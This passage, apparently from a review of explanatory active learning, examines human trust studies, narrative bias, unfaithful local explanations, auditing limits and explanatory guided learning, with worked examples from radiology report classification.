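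These findings are best treated as hypotheses to test in larger studies. Only 11 of the 36 participants had no knowledge of AI, an average of fewer than four per interface. Ghai and colleagues also tested many combinations of interface and personal trait, and several of the results are right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Does correcting mistakes lower trust?

A supervisor in explanatory active learning corrects the model as well as watching it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested how correcting a system affects people's opinion of it. The researchers showed 153 Mechanical Turk workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around the faces that an AI system had supposedly found. They had placed the boxes by hand, and 18 of the photographs contained an error.

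About half of the participants corrected the boxes, believing that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only said whether the boxes were right. The researchers also varied when the errors appeared, so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

Participants who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less (both p < 0.01), even when it seemed to improve in response. The effects were modest, with corrections accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember an error better after spending time fixing it.

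Only one of the two groups made corrections, and only that group believed that the system was learning. The same researchers later separated these two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which combined part of the 2020 data with new participants, 107 people in all, and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Believing that the system was learning made no difference. Making corrections had a weaker effect than before. The difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.05), and trust did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered both. Participants who made corrections had a more negative view of how the system had changed. In all groups, estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first and third rounds.

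Honeycutt and colleagues also cite *In Automation We Trust* (2020) as evidence that people can come to distrust a system when they correct its errors for active learning.

In two further experiments in the 2026 paper, with 144 Mechanical Turk workers and 94 students, participants thought that the classifier was improving over time, the opposite of the earlier result. They checked whether it had correctly assigned short passages to a history or a computer science textbook. They also saw the five words that had contributed most to each decision, and one group could replace these with better ones. The classifier's accuracy was again 80% in every round, but all groups thought it was improving, including people who had no reason to believe it was learning. The experiment with students varied the order of the passages, so an unlucky order cannot explain the result.

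The text experiments cannot show whether the explanations raised people's estimates, because every participant saw the word lists and there was no group to compare them with. The explanations may have had an effect, since a list of words gives a reason for a decision and a box around a face hardly does. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers point to subjectivity, since people can disagree about which five words matter most, while a box is plainly right or wrong. A rising estimate also does not necessarily mean that people ended up overrating the classifier, because their first estimates may have been too low.

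### First impressions

A model in active learning usually makes more mistakes at the start, so the supervisor's first impression may be bad. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested how much it matters when people see a model's mistakes. They asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as using only rectangular boards to cut carrots. The students used a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. It recognised some things reliably, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples.

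Some students began with rules that relied on the tool's strengths, and the rest began with rules that exposed its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which consisted of the relevant parts of the video and the tool's confidence in each item it had detected.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, probably because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Explanations did not remove either effect.

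Explanations also didn't help the students predict what the tool would do. The students were shown 12 video frames, each paired with a search, and had to say whether the tool would report a match. They were right 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their answers. They had also run fewer searches per rule, either because the explanations saved them work or because they stopped checking sooner. Their higher confidence without higher accuracy is the clearest sign among these studies that explanations can make people feel they understand a model better than they do.

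The argument about narrative bias partly motivated the much larger experiments in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, which found only small effects of order. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly explained why a classifier had detected a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were right. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The corrections were almost equally good in all three groups, and participants' final boxes overlapped the correct ones by about 76% on average.

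The order in which participants saw the model's errors affected how far they followed it on difficult photographs where its box was wrong. Among participants who saw most of the errors early, final boxes overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. The three groups rated the model about the same, averaging 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale of perceived accuracy and trust. Given the size of the groups and the spread of the answers, a true difference of more than about a third of a point between the rising and falling groups is unlikely.

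The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions, with a supposed update of the model in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. In the second session, 60% were right for every group. By the end, the first session had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the model or on how they rated it.

People may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. If so, supervisors in active learning might judge the model mainly by its recent queries, and an average over all queries would be a poor measure of their impression. However, the participants heard about a single update after 40 photographs, and people may not reset their expectations in the same way when a model retrains after every label.

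The results on order may differ because the studies involved different kinds of errors. The cooking tool failed on particular objects, so a student could form a belief about what it was good at and apply it to the next rule. The misplaced boxes followed no such pattern. High-confidence mistakes tend to cluster, so the cooking study is the closer parallel in this respect, even though it involved no active learning.

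### Mistakes that the supervisor never sees

To test for narrative bias, an experiment has to restrict what people see and then ask about cases they haven't seen. The studies differ on both points:

| Study | Year | Who chose the cases | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teso and Kersting | 2018 | Researchers | Whether the machine had learned the rule |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | 2020 | Researchers | Accuracy on the photographs just seen, and trust |
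| Ghai and colleagues | 2020 | The model | Trust in using the model |
| Nourani and colleagues | 2021 | Participants, guided by the rules they checked | Accuracy on particular objects and overall |
| *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* | 2025 | Researchers | Perceived accuracy and trust |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, text experiments | 2026 | Researchers | Chance of classifying a passage correctly, and trust |

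None of these studies hid a region of failure from participants. Even when researchers varied the order of errors within a task, everyone eventually saw them. The results therefore concern how people weigh mistakes they have seen, not narrative bias, which comes from unseen mistakes.

The textbook classifier was trained on only the first 70% of each book, so its training data lacked the words that appeared only in later chapters. This was a particular problem for the history book. But the researchers showed participants passages on which the classifier was about as accurate as it was overall, so they got a fair view of its accuracy.

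Ghai and colleagues did let the model choose the cases, so their study is the closest to a real test. But it had no group that saw random cases, and participants didn't have to estimate the model's accuracy. The results therefore can't show whether the queries gave participants a better or worse opinion of the model than a fair sample would have.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that settled the question would show people the same model through different cases:

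1. Train a classifier on data with a known gap, so that it makes high-confidence mistakes. Then stop the training and measure its true accuracy on a large random set. If training continued, the two ways of choosing cases would produce two different models.
2. Show each participant 50 cases. For half of the participants, the model's uncertainty decides which ones. The other half see random cases, with a fresh draw for each person so that one lucky sample can't decide the result.
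3. Within each half, show some participants only the predictions and others the predictions with local explanations.
4. Ask everyone how many of 100 new random cases the model would get right, and pay a bonus for accurate answers.

Each person's error is their estimate of the model's accuracy minus its true accuracy. The groups that see random cases show how far people misjudge a model even from a fair sample. Any extra error in the other groups comes from the choice of cases. If this extra error is larger with explanations than without them, explanations make the problem worse.

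Going by the earlier example with 1,000 cases, people who assume that the model does equally well everywhere will give estimates about 7 points too high after the easy queries and 19 points too low after the hard ones. People who realise that the queries are a special selection should give estimates closer to those of the groups with random cases. The experiment needs at least two data sets, one where the classes are cleanly separated and one where they overlap, because the direction of the bias probably depends on this difference.

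It would also need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group would need about 75 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap between two groups. With 12 per group, as in the study by Ghai and colleagues, the gap would have to be about 18 points for the same chance of detection. Testing whether explanations widen the gap by 7 points would take roughly twice as many people per group as detecting a 7-point gap, because it means comparing two differences.

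A useful variation would tell some participants that the model queries the cases that are hardest for it. If that sentence were enough to correct their estimates, the remedy would be very easy to apply. A second version should keep training the model and ask participants for an estimate every ten queries, since a supervisor who watches a model improve may judge it differently from one who sees a model that isn't changing.

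## What if the explanation of a single prediction is itself wrong?

An unfaithful explanation, one that misdescribes what the model computed, can mislead a supervisor even about a typical case. The supervisor may not notice, because people easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility. A doctor will find "haemorrhage" a sensible reason for the label "urgent" whether or not the classifier used the word. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically strict.

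### Why LIME varies between runs

LIME fits its linear model to a random set of altered copies of the input. A second run draws different copies, and because real classifiers aren't exactly linear, the best-fitting weights change a little. LIME shows only a limited number of words, so a small change in weight can change which words appear in the explanation.

Suppose LIME shows two words per report. "Haemorrhage" always comes first, and the second word is either "portable" or "ward", which have average weights of 0.25 and 0.24. If each weight varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, "portable" appears in about 64% of runs and "ward" in the rest, so two supervisors could see different reasons for the same prediction.

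Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each explanation and kept the features it picked most often, which they say made the explanations much more stable. In this example, "portable" would win a vote over ten runs about 81% of the time, but ten runs can also give the same wrong answer.

### A fault that the explanation hides

Take a classifier that has learned a shortcut from two words, "portable" and "bedside", which usually appear together. It starts from a probability of 0.1 for "urgent", adds 0.2 if the report contains "haemorrhage", and adds 0.6 if it contains at least one of the two shortcut words. The supervisor sees a report with all three words:

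| Words deleted | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| "haemorrhage" | 0.7 |
| "portable" | 0.9 |
| "bedside" | 0.9 |
| "portable" and "bedside" | 0.3 |

If LIME uses a very small neighbourhood, only the copies with at most one word missing count, and it gives "haemorrhage" a weight of 0.2 and the other two words zero. If all eight possible copies count equally, "haemorrhage" still gets 0.2, but the other two words get 0.3 each. The neighbourhood size therefore determines whether the supervisor sees the shortcut, and repeating the run doesn't change that.

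When the explanation uses the small neighbourhood, the supervisor sees a correct label and a good reason, and corrects nothing. They couldn't mark "portable" in CAIPI anyway, because a correction can include only words that the explanation highlights. The classifier therefore still uses the shortcut after retraining. Later, a patient with a haemorrhage has an ordinary scan. The report contains neither shortcut word, and the classifier gives "urgent" a probability of 0.3.

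Someone who can run the classifier could find the fault by deleting both words at once. But a report of 100 different words has 4,950 pairs, and a shortcut may involve more than two words.

### A fault that the explanation invents

Some methods for explaining image classifiers depend only weakly on what the network has learned. Guided Backprop, for example, passes the gradient back from the output to the pixels and discards negative values at each layer. The resulting explanation tends to trace the outlines in the picture, so it looks much the same whatever the network's weights are.

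After its correction, the classifier of shirts and trousers gives shape a weight of 1 and the patch a weight of 0. Suppose an explanation method sensitive to sharp edges highlights the patch anyway. The supervisor marks the patch as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds five copies of the shirt with random patches. Every copy already has a score of $1 \times 1 + 0 \times \text{patch} = 1$, so retraining changes nothing. After 40 such corrections, the labelled set contains 200 useless copies and the explanations still highlight the patch.

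The supervisor may conclude that the system ignores their feedback, and Teso and colleagues warn that people who think this may stop giving feedback. In Teso and Kersting's questionnaire, bad explanations sharply lowered respondents' trust, so the supervisor may also reject a sound model.

### Can explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training models with known faults. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. In the defective models' training data, one class carried a shortcut: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as defective if adding the shortcut to pictures from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class,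 and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

They then measured how closely each explanation resembled a map that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. All the pictures in this comparison contained the tag, but only the defective models used it.

| Method | Hands, defective model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, defective model | Dogs, sound model |
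|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but often also when it did not. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound model than for the defective one. A supervisor looking at these maps would have little chance of telling the two models apart. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

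To imitate a user who doesn't suspect a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on pictures that didn't contain the shortcut. On the hand X-rays, the Guided Backprop maps had a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. The high figure fits the idea that Guided Backprop mostly traces outlines. But this comparison is a weaker test of faithfulness, because even a perfectly faithful map could not have shown the fault in a picture without a tag.

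The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training examples that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the tester names. A control group saw only predictions.

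Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the defective model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led these participants to reject the model. That is fair, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but the explanations made people more doubtful. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

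*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on this task and suggests, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unsuspected shortcuts. The safest use of local explanations is probably to check a specific suspicion on cases that contain the suspected feature, and to compare the result with that from a model known to be sound.

### How many explained cases an auditor needs

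Developers can deliberately manipulate explanations to make a model look better than it is. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) asks whether outsiders could detect unfaithful explanations, deliberate or not. The auditor receives a random set of cases with the model's prediction and explanation for each, and cannot run the model on other cases.

They treat an explanation of case $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should agree with the model $f$ inside that region. Its local loss is the share of cases in the region on which the two disagree:

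$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\,[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\,]$$

To estimate how often this loss exceeds some tolerance, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside the same regions. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of all cases, the number of cases needed grows roughly like $1/\lambda$. With far fewer, every auditing method will, for some classifier and set of explanations, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method for which the number of cases needed grows at about this rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

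With 50 explained cases and regions that each cover 1% of the data, a region contains on average only about 0.5 other explained cases. Regions can be far smaller than this. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation with a local loss below one sixth covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, but even in 10 dimensions this limit is about one case in 20,000, and in 20 dimensions it is about one in 1.2 billion.

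The results don't cover SHAP, because its explanations don't come with a clear region. SHAP is a popular method that divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of features. More importantly, the limit disappears if the auditor can run the model on inputs they choose, as a team that trains its own classifier can. A hospital that sees only a vendor's decisions and explanations can't do this, and reading more of them is unlikely to help much.

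### What one explanation implies about other cases

A supervisor who reads that "portable" raised one report's score will expect it to raise the scores of similar reports. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study when such conclusions are justified. ("Post-hoc" means that a separate method produces the explanation after the model has made its prediction.)

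They start from the set of functions the user thinks the model might be. The prediction for a case rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of outputs on a random sample of other cases than the functions left by the prediction alone.

For example, suppose a model gives a 10 mm wide bleed a score of 0.80, and the gradient there is 0.05 per millimetre. If the user knows that the gradient changes by at most 0.01 for each extra millimetre, the score at 12 mm must be $0.80 + 0.10 \pm 0.02$, which is between 0.88 and 0.92. Without such a limit, the curve could bend sharply just beyond 10 mm, and the score at 12 mm could be anything.

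Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions in general, even with a limit on the gradient | Functions whose gradient is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor: a rule under which the model mostly gives the same label | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
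| Counterfactual: a case with a different label | Deep trees and continuous functions, if a closer such case may exist | Trees with a known maximum depth, or all of these functions if no closer case exists |

The negative results hold even when the method computes its explanation exactly. The proofs change the function only in tiny parts of the input space, which produces the required explanation without affecting the function's outputs on the sample. This works for any finite number of explained cases, so for these functions 50 explanations are no more informative than one.

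This standard is strict because only what a user can rule out with certainty counts. A trained classifier is rarely as erratic as the theory allows, and the proofs cover only tabular data. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging. Correcting a shortcut in explanatory active learning is this kind of debugging, and the team can test the retrained model to see whether the correction worked. Judging the whole model from explained queries is riskier because the theory does not support such conclusions without further knowledge of the model.

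### Models whose explanation is part of the calculation

One response is to use a model that computes its prediction from its explanation. Teso, in *CALIMOCHO*, a system from 2019, combined explanatory active learning with self-explaining neural networks and tested it on the coloured pictures that Teso and Kersting had used for CAIPI. A self-explaining network calculates a score of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\, c_j(x)$$

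Each $c_j(x)$ is a feature or concept that people can understand, and the network computes the weights $w_j(x)$ for each input. These weights are the explanation, and they don't vary from run to run because they involve no sampling. The contributions add up exactly to the score. A supervisor's correction can act directly on the weights the model uses.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) extends the idea with networks that make a linear prediction for each input from learned features, and applies them to image classification and segmentation. Teso and colleagues list several methods in which the supervisor corrects the concepts behind a prediction instead of individual pixels or words. Most of these methods add a penalty during training, as Ross and colleagues did for pixels.

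An explanation can add up exactly to the prediction and still hide a shortcut, because the weights depend on the whole input. In the earlier example with three words, a self-explaining network could give "haemorrhage" a weight of 0.8 when "portable" or "bedside" is present and 0.2 when neither is. The weight of 0.8 and the starting value of 0.1 add up to the same 0.9 as before, but the explanation would show only "haemorrhage". Designers therefore usually penalise weights that change quickly between similar inputs, which is close to the condition that Günther and colleagues found for gradients.

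*SIC* (2025), which presents an interpretable image classifier, counts explanations as faithful only if they add up to the output and also meet several other formal conditions.

Concept labels can also be wrong, since a part of the network labelled "bleeding" may really respond to the type of scanner. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, found a related problem in standard image networks. These networks can be reinterpreted as self-explaining, with built-in prototypes that stand for their classes, but the prototypes alone don't represent the data accurately. Replacing the last layer with one based on clusters of the data solved this without reducing performance.

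Self-explaining models also leave the choice of queries unchanged, so they do nothing about the narrative bias that Popordanoska and colleagues described.

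## Does it help if the supervisor picks the examples from a summary of the whole model?

To avoid narrative bias, Popordanoska and colleagues proposed letting the supervisor, rather than the model, choose the examples. In their method, explanatory guided learning, the supervisor uses a global explanation, a summary of how the model treats all inputs, to look for cases that the model gets wrong.

In simulations, the method clearly beat active learning on the artificial data with the red clusters, but on average it did no better on real data. The simulated supervisor knew every correct label, so these results are weak evidence of how well a person could find the model's mistakes.

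### How the method works

Each round has five steps:

1. The system trains the classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It approximates the classifier with a few rules or clusters.
3. It shows these to the supervisor, along with the cases that each one covers.
4. The supervisor picks out one or more cases that the summary labels wrongly and gives the correct labels.
5. The system adds these cases to the labelled set, and the next round begins.

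For step 2, the system looks for a summary $g$ of the classifier $f$ that is both accurate and simple:

$$\pi(f) = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\bigl[M(f(x), g(x))\bigr] + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how often $g$ and $f$ disagree, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complex $g$ is, for example by counting its rules. A higher $\lambda$ gives a shorter but less accurate summary. The formula compares the summary with the model's predictions, not with the true labels, so the system can estimate it from unlabelled cases.

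The first of the two 2020 papers summarized the model with ten clusters, each represented by a typical case and its predicted label. In the second, Popordanoska and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the classifier's predictions and turned it into rules, usually between 5 and 30. One rule, from data on hepatitis patients, predicts death for patients older than 38.5 and no older than 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme measured in blood tests) is above 73. A doctor who remembers a 45-year-old with a level of 90 who survived can offer that patient as a counterexample. A supervisor who can't judge the rule directly can look through the cases it covers for a wrong label.

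### Guided learning, where people search without a summary

The method extends guided learning, in which people supply examples without seeing what the model has learned. Attenberg and Provost proposed having people search for examples of each class, for instance with a search engine, instead of labelling pages the system picks. If one page in 1,000 belongs to the rare class, someone labelling random pages has to label about 30,000 to find 30 from that class.

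Finding even one rare example can help a great deal. Suppose reports are urgent only if some measurement falls within an unknown interval covering 1% of its range. It takes about 100 random labels to find an urgent report. Once somebody has found one, ten more labels on each side locate the ends of the interval to within a thousandth of the range. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* that a learner that can ask for labels sometimes does exponentially better if it can also ask a person to search for counterexamples.

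Attenberg and Provost tested guided learning on six text collections, in which the common class outnumbered the rare one by between 20 and 200 to one. Their simulated searcher drew equal numbers of examples at random from the two classes. Classifiers improved much faster this way than with uncertainty sampling. In another test, at a ratio of 10,000 to one, uncertainty sampling could not reliably find any rare examples in 10,000 draws.

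Finding an example may cost more than labelling one. On the newsgroup posts, the two approaches gave equal value for money when it cost about eight times as much. When the researchers used outsourced workers, finding several hundred rare pages cost about twice as much per page as labelling. They expect the cost to rise once searchers have found the obvious examples.

They also point out that a real searcher doesn't pick examples at random from a class. People may keep finding the same well-known kinds of hate speech, for example, and a searcher who knows nothing about the model can't tell which kinds it already recognises. A summary of the model is meant to show which ones it does.

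### What the theory guarantees

Popordanoska and colleagues support their method with a result from machine teaching, which studies how a teacher who knows the correct classifier can convey it with few examples. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that rules out every wrong classifier the learner might choose. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) considered a teacher who doesn't know which classifiers the learner is choosing from.

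Without feedback from the learner, such a teacher may have to label every case in the pool. Suppose all reports are routine, but the learner might classify one particular report as urgent unless the teacher labels it. If the teacher doesn't know which report that is, it can't safely leave any out.

With feedback, the teacher can do much better. In the procedure that Dasgupta and colleagues propose, every case starts with a small weight and a random threshold. In each round, the teacher checks which cases the current classifier gets wrong and doubles their weights until they add up to at least 1. Any case whose weight passes its threshold becomes a teaching example, so cases that the classifier keeps getting wrong are the most likely to be chosen. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure stops with the correct classifier within a limited number of rounds, and the expected number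 of examples is at most

$$\bigl(1 + t \log_2 (2|X|)\bigr)\Bigl(\ln |H| + \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}\Bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the size of the smallest teaching set, $|X|$ the number of cases in the pool and $|H|$ the number of classifiers that the learner might choose. With $t = 5$, a million possible classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit for a pool of about a million cases is roughly 1,800 examples, less than 0.2% of the pool. For a pool of 1,024 cases it is 941, or about 92%. In practice the procedure can need far fewer examples than the limit. On one artificial set of 4,000 points, 19 examples gave an accuracy within one percentage point of that reached with all 4,000.

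Popordanoska and colleagues apply this result to summaries. Their teacher compares the summary of the current model, $g = \pi(f)$, with the summary of the correct classifier, $g^* = \pi(f^*)$, and teaches until the two are the same. $L(a,b)$ is the share of cases on which classifiers $a$ and $b$ disagree. The worst mismatch between a model and its summary is $\rho$, the largest value of $L(f, \pi(f))$ over all classifiers $f$ the learner might choose, including the correct one.

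If the final model $f$ gets a case wrong, it disagrees with $f^*$ there. Going from $f$ to $g$, then to $g^*$ and then to $f^*$, the label must change at least once along the way. The share of cases where $f$ is wrong therefore can't exceed the sum of the three disagreements, which is the triangle inequality:

$$L(f, f^*) \;\leq\; L(f, g) + L(g, g^*) + L(g^*, f^*) \;\leq\; \rho + 0 + \rho \;=\; 2\rho$$

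With $\rho = 0.05$ and 1,000 cases, the model differs from its summary on at most 50 cases, and the correct classifier differs from its own summary on at most 50. The model therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, an error of 10%. With two classes, it makes fewer than 100 mistakes if the two groups of 50 overlap, because the two label changes cancel out in the shared cases.

Working with summaries also reduces the number of examples, because there are usually fewer possible summaries than classifiers. With 1,000 possible summaries and a smallest teaching set of three, the limit on examples for a pool of a million cases falls from about 1,800 to about 630.

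However, a guarantee of at most 10% error is weak when the class that matters is rare. On the artificial data, a classifier that labels every point blue has an error of only 9.6%, so it would satisfy the bound with $\rho = 0.05$ without finding any red cluster.

In the proof, the teacher also labels each example using the simplified correct classifier $g^*$. If $g^*$ leaves out a rare sign of an emergency, the teacher labels reports with that sign "routine". The method asks the supervisor for the true label, so the theorem doesn't quite describe it. The teacher also has to check the pool case by case, so *Teaching a black-box learner* describes the underlying procedure as better suited to teaching machines than people. The theory therefore makes it plausible that a summary contains enough information to teach a fairly accurate classifier, but not that a person could use that information.

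### Results with a simulated supervisor

Popordanoska and colleagues compared their rule-based version with guided learning and two forms of active learning, on the artificial data and the 15 real data sets. Each method received 100 labels, one per round. The table shows macro F1 on the test set, averaged over all rounds, so a method scores well if the classifier improves quickly. The last two rows average the results over the real data sets, first in their original form and then with planted high-confidence mistakes.

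| | Guided learning | Uncertainty sampling | Density-weighted sampling | Explanatory guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Real data | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Real data with planted mistakes | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On the artificial data, the method performed best by a wide margin. Active learning rarely found new red clusters. Half of guided learning's labels went to red points, so it should have reached nearly all of the clusters by the end. But it had too few blue labels to mark the clusters' edges, so the classifier misclassified many blue points as red.

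On the original real data, explanatory guided learning scored best or tied for best on eight of the 15 sets, and scored worst on four. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between test folds. It trailed by the most on the "phoneme" set, where it scored 0.63 and uncertainty sampling scored 0.71.

The last row is more surprising, because the method was designed to catch high-confidence mistakes. Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that the method tends to learn better classifiers when such mistakes are present. It had the best or joint best score on seven of the 15 modified sets, but its average was almost the same as uncertainty sampling's.

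The supervisor in these tests was a program with access to all the correct labels. It calculated an F1 score for each rule by comparing the rule with the truth, chose a rule with a low score and returned a random case that the model got wrong under that rule. To imitate less attentive people, the researchers made the choice of rule partly random:

$$P(\text{rule } i) = \frac{\exp(\theta m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta m_j)}$$

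Here $m_i$ is 1 minus the F1 of rule $i$, and $\theta$ stands for attention. For three rules with F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the probabilities are:

| Attention | Worst rule (0.5) | Middle rule (0.6) | Best rule (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 100$ | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | about 0% |
| $\theta = 10$ | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| $\theta = 1$ | 39% | 35% | 26% |

The main results used $\theta = 100$. Lowering it to 1 did not substantially reduce performance on the artificial data or on a set of banknote measurements, and performance improved on a set of German credit data. Popordanoska and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works even with inattentive supervisors.

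But this supervisor was inattentive only when choosing a rule. Whichever rule it picked, it still returned an example the model had got wrong, with the correct label. A real person who isn't paying attention would also overlook errors within a rule and object to correct predictions, which this supervisor never did.

The result also raises doubts about how much the summary contributed. With $\theta = 1$, the supervisor chooses rules almost at random, which is close to returning random mistakes without a summary. If choosing this way works about as well, most of the benefit on the artificial data probably came from knowing where the mistakes were. The cluster version in the first paper is more favourable to summaries, because a supervisor who tended to choose the clusters with the most mistakes did better than one who chose almost at random. Neither paper compares the method with a supervisor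 who returns random mistakes without seeing a summary, which would show directly what the summary adds.

### Does it avoid narrative bias?

Explanatory guided learning had the lowest reported narrative bias on every data set. On "australian", for example, its bias was −0.83, compared with −0.31 for uncertainty sampling. Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that the method protects the supervisor from narrative bias.

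These figures mostly reflect how the simulation works. As long as the model makes any mistakes, the simulated supervisor returns one of them, so the model gets every query wrong and its F1 on the queries is zero. The bias is this F1 minus the test F1, so on "australian", where the test F1 was 0.83, it is −0.83. The reported bias equals minus the test F1 to two decimal places in 18 of the 30 results on original and modified real data. On easy data sets, there are soon no mistakes left to return, so the supervisor returns random cases, which the model gets right, and the bias is closer to zero.

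A value of −0.83 is also no better than −0.31 if the aim is an accurate impression, because someone who judged the model by these queries alone would think it was always wrong. Popordanoska and colleagues reply that the supervisor sees the whole summary, not just individual queries, so a low value only means that the summary was useful for finding bad mistakes. That is fair, but it also means that the value doesn't measure the supervisor's impression and can't show that the impression was accurate.

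The triangle inequality gives a better argument for the method. Suppose the supervisor knows the correct label of every case, works out how often the summary is wrong and takes that as the model's error. Then the estimate can't be far off:

$$\bigl|\,L(g, f^*) - L(f, f^*)\,\bigr| \;\leq\; L(f, g)$$

If the summary agrees with the model on 95% of cases, the estimate is within five percentage points of the true error. There is no such limit when the supervisor judges the model by explained queries. But few supervisors know the correct label of every case, and the most harmful mistakes may still fall within those five percentage points.

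### What a summary can leave out

Take 1,000 head scan reports, of which 120 contain the word "haemorrhage". Suppose the classifier labels these "urgent", except for ten that also contain "postoperative". It labels those ten, and all reports without "haemorrhage", "routine". The ten are in fact urgent. Say that each rule in the summary adds 0.02 to the quantity that the system minimises:

| Summary | Disagreement with the model | Penalty for rules | Total |
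|---|---|---|---|
| "Haemorrhage" means urgent; anything else is routine | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| The same, but "haemorrhage" with "postoperative" means routine | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The system chooses the shorter summary because its total is lower. The supervisor reads that reports of haemorrhage are urgent, agrees, and never learns that the model misses ten emergencies. In this case the summary itself makes the model look better than it is.

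An extra rule is worth including only if it corrects the summary on more than a share $\lambda$ of all cases. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.005 would bring back the third rule but also let in others that correct only slightly more than 0.5% of cases. Teso and colleagues note that covering everything requires rules for ever narrower slices of the data, which makes the whole set harder to interpret. On the artificial data, a complete summary would need at least 25 rules for the red clusters alone, plus more for the blue space between them.

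A perfectly accurate summary can also fail to reveal a mistake. Suppose the classifier has never seen the phrase "hyperdense basilar artery" and labels every report without "haemorrhage" as routine. A summary that states this rule is accurate, but the rule is wrong. A radiologist may remember that a clot can be an emergency without any bleeding and supply a report that contradicts the rule, but a supervisor who doesn't know this will think the rule is sensible.

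They could still read the reports the rule covers, but there are 880 of them. If ten are urgent, a person reading in random order would have to read about 80 on average to find the first, assuming they recognised it. In the experiments, each mistake the supervisor returned counted as one query, the same as one label in active learning.

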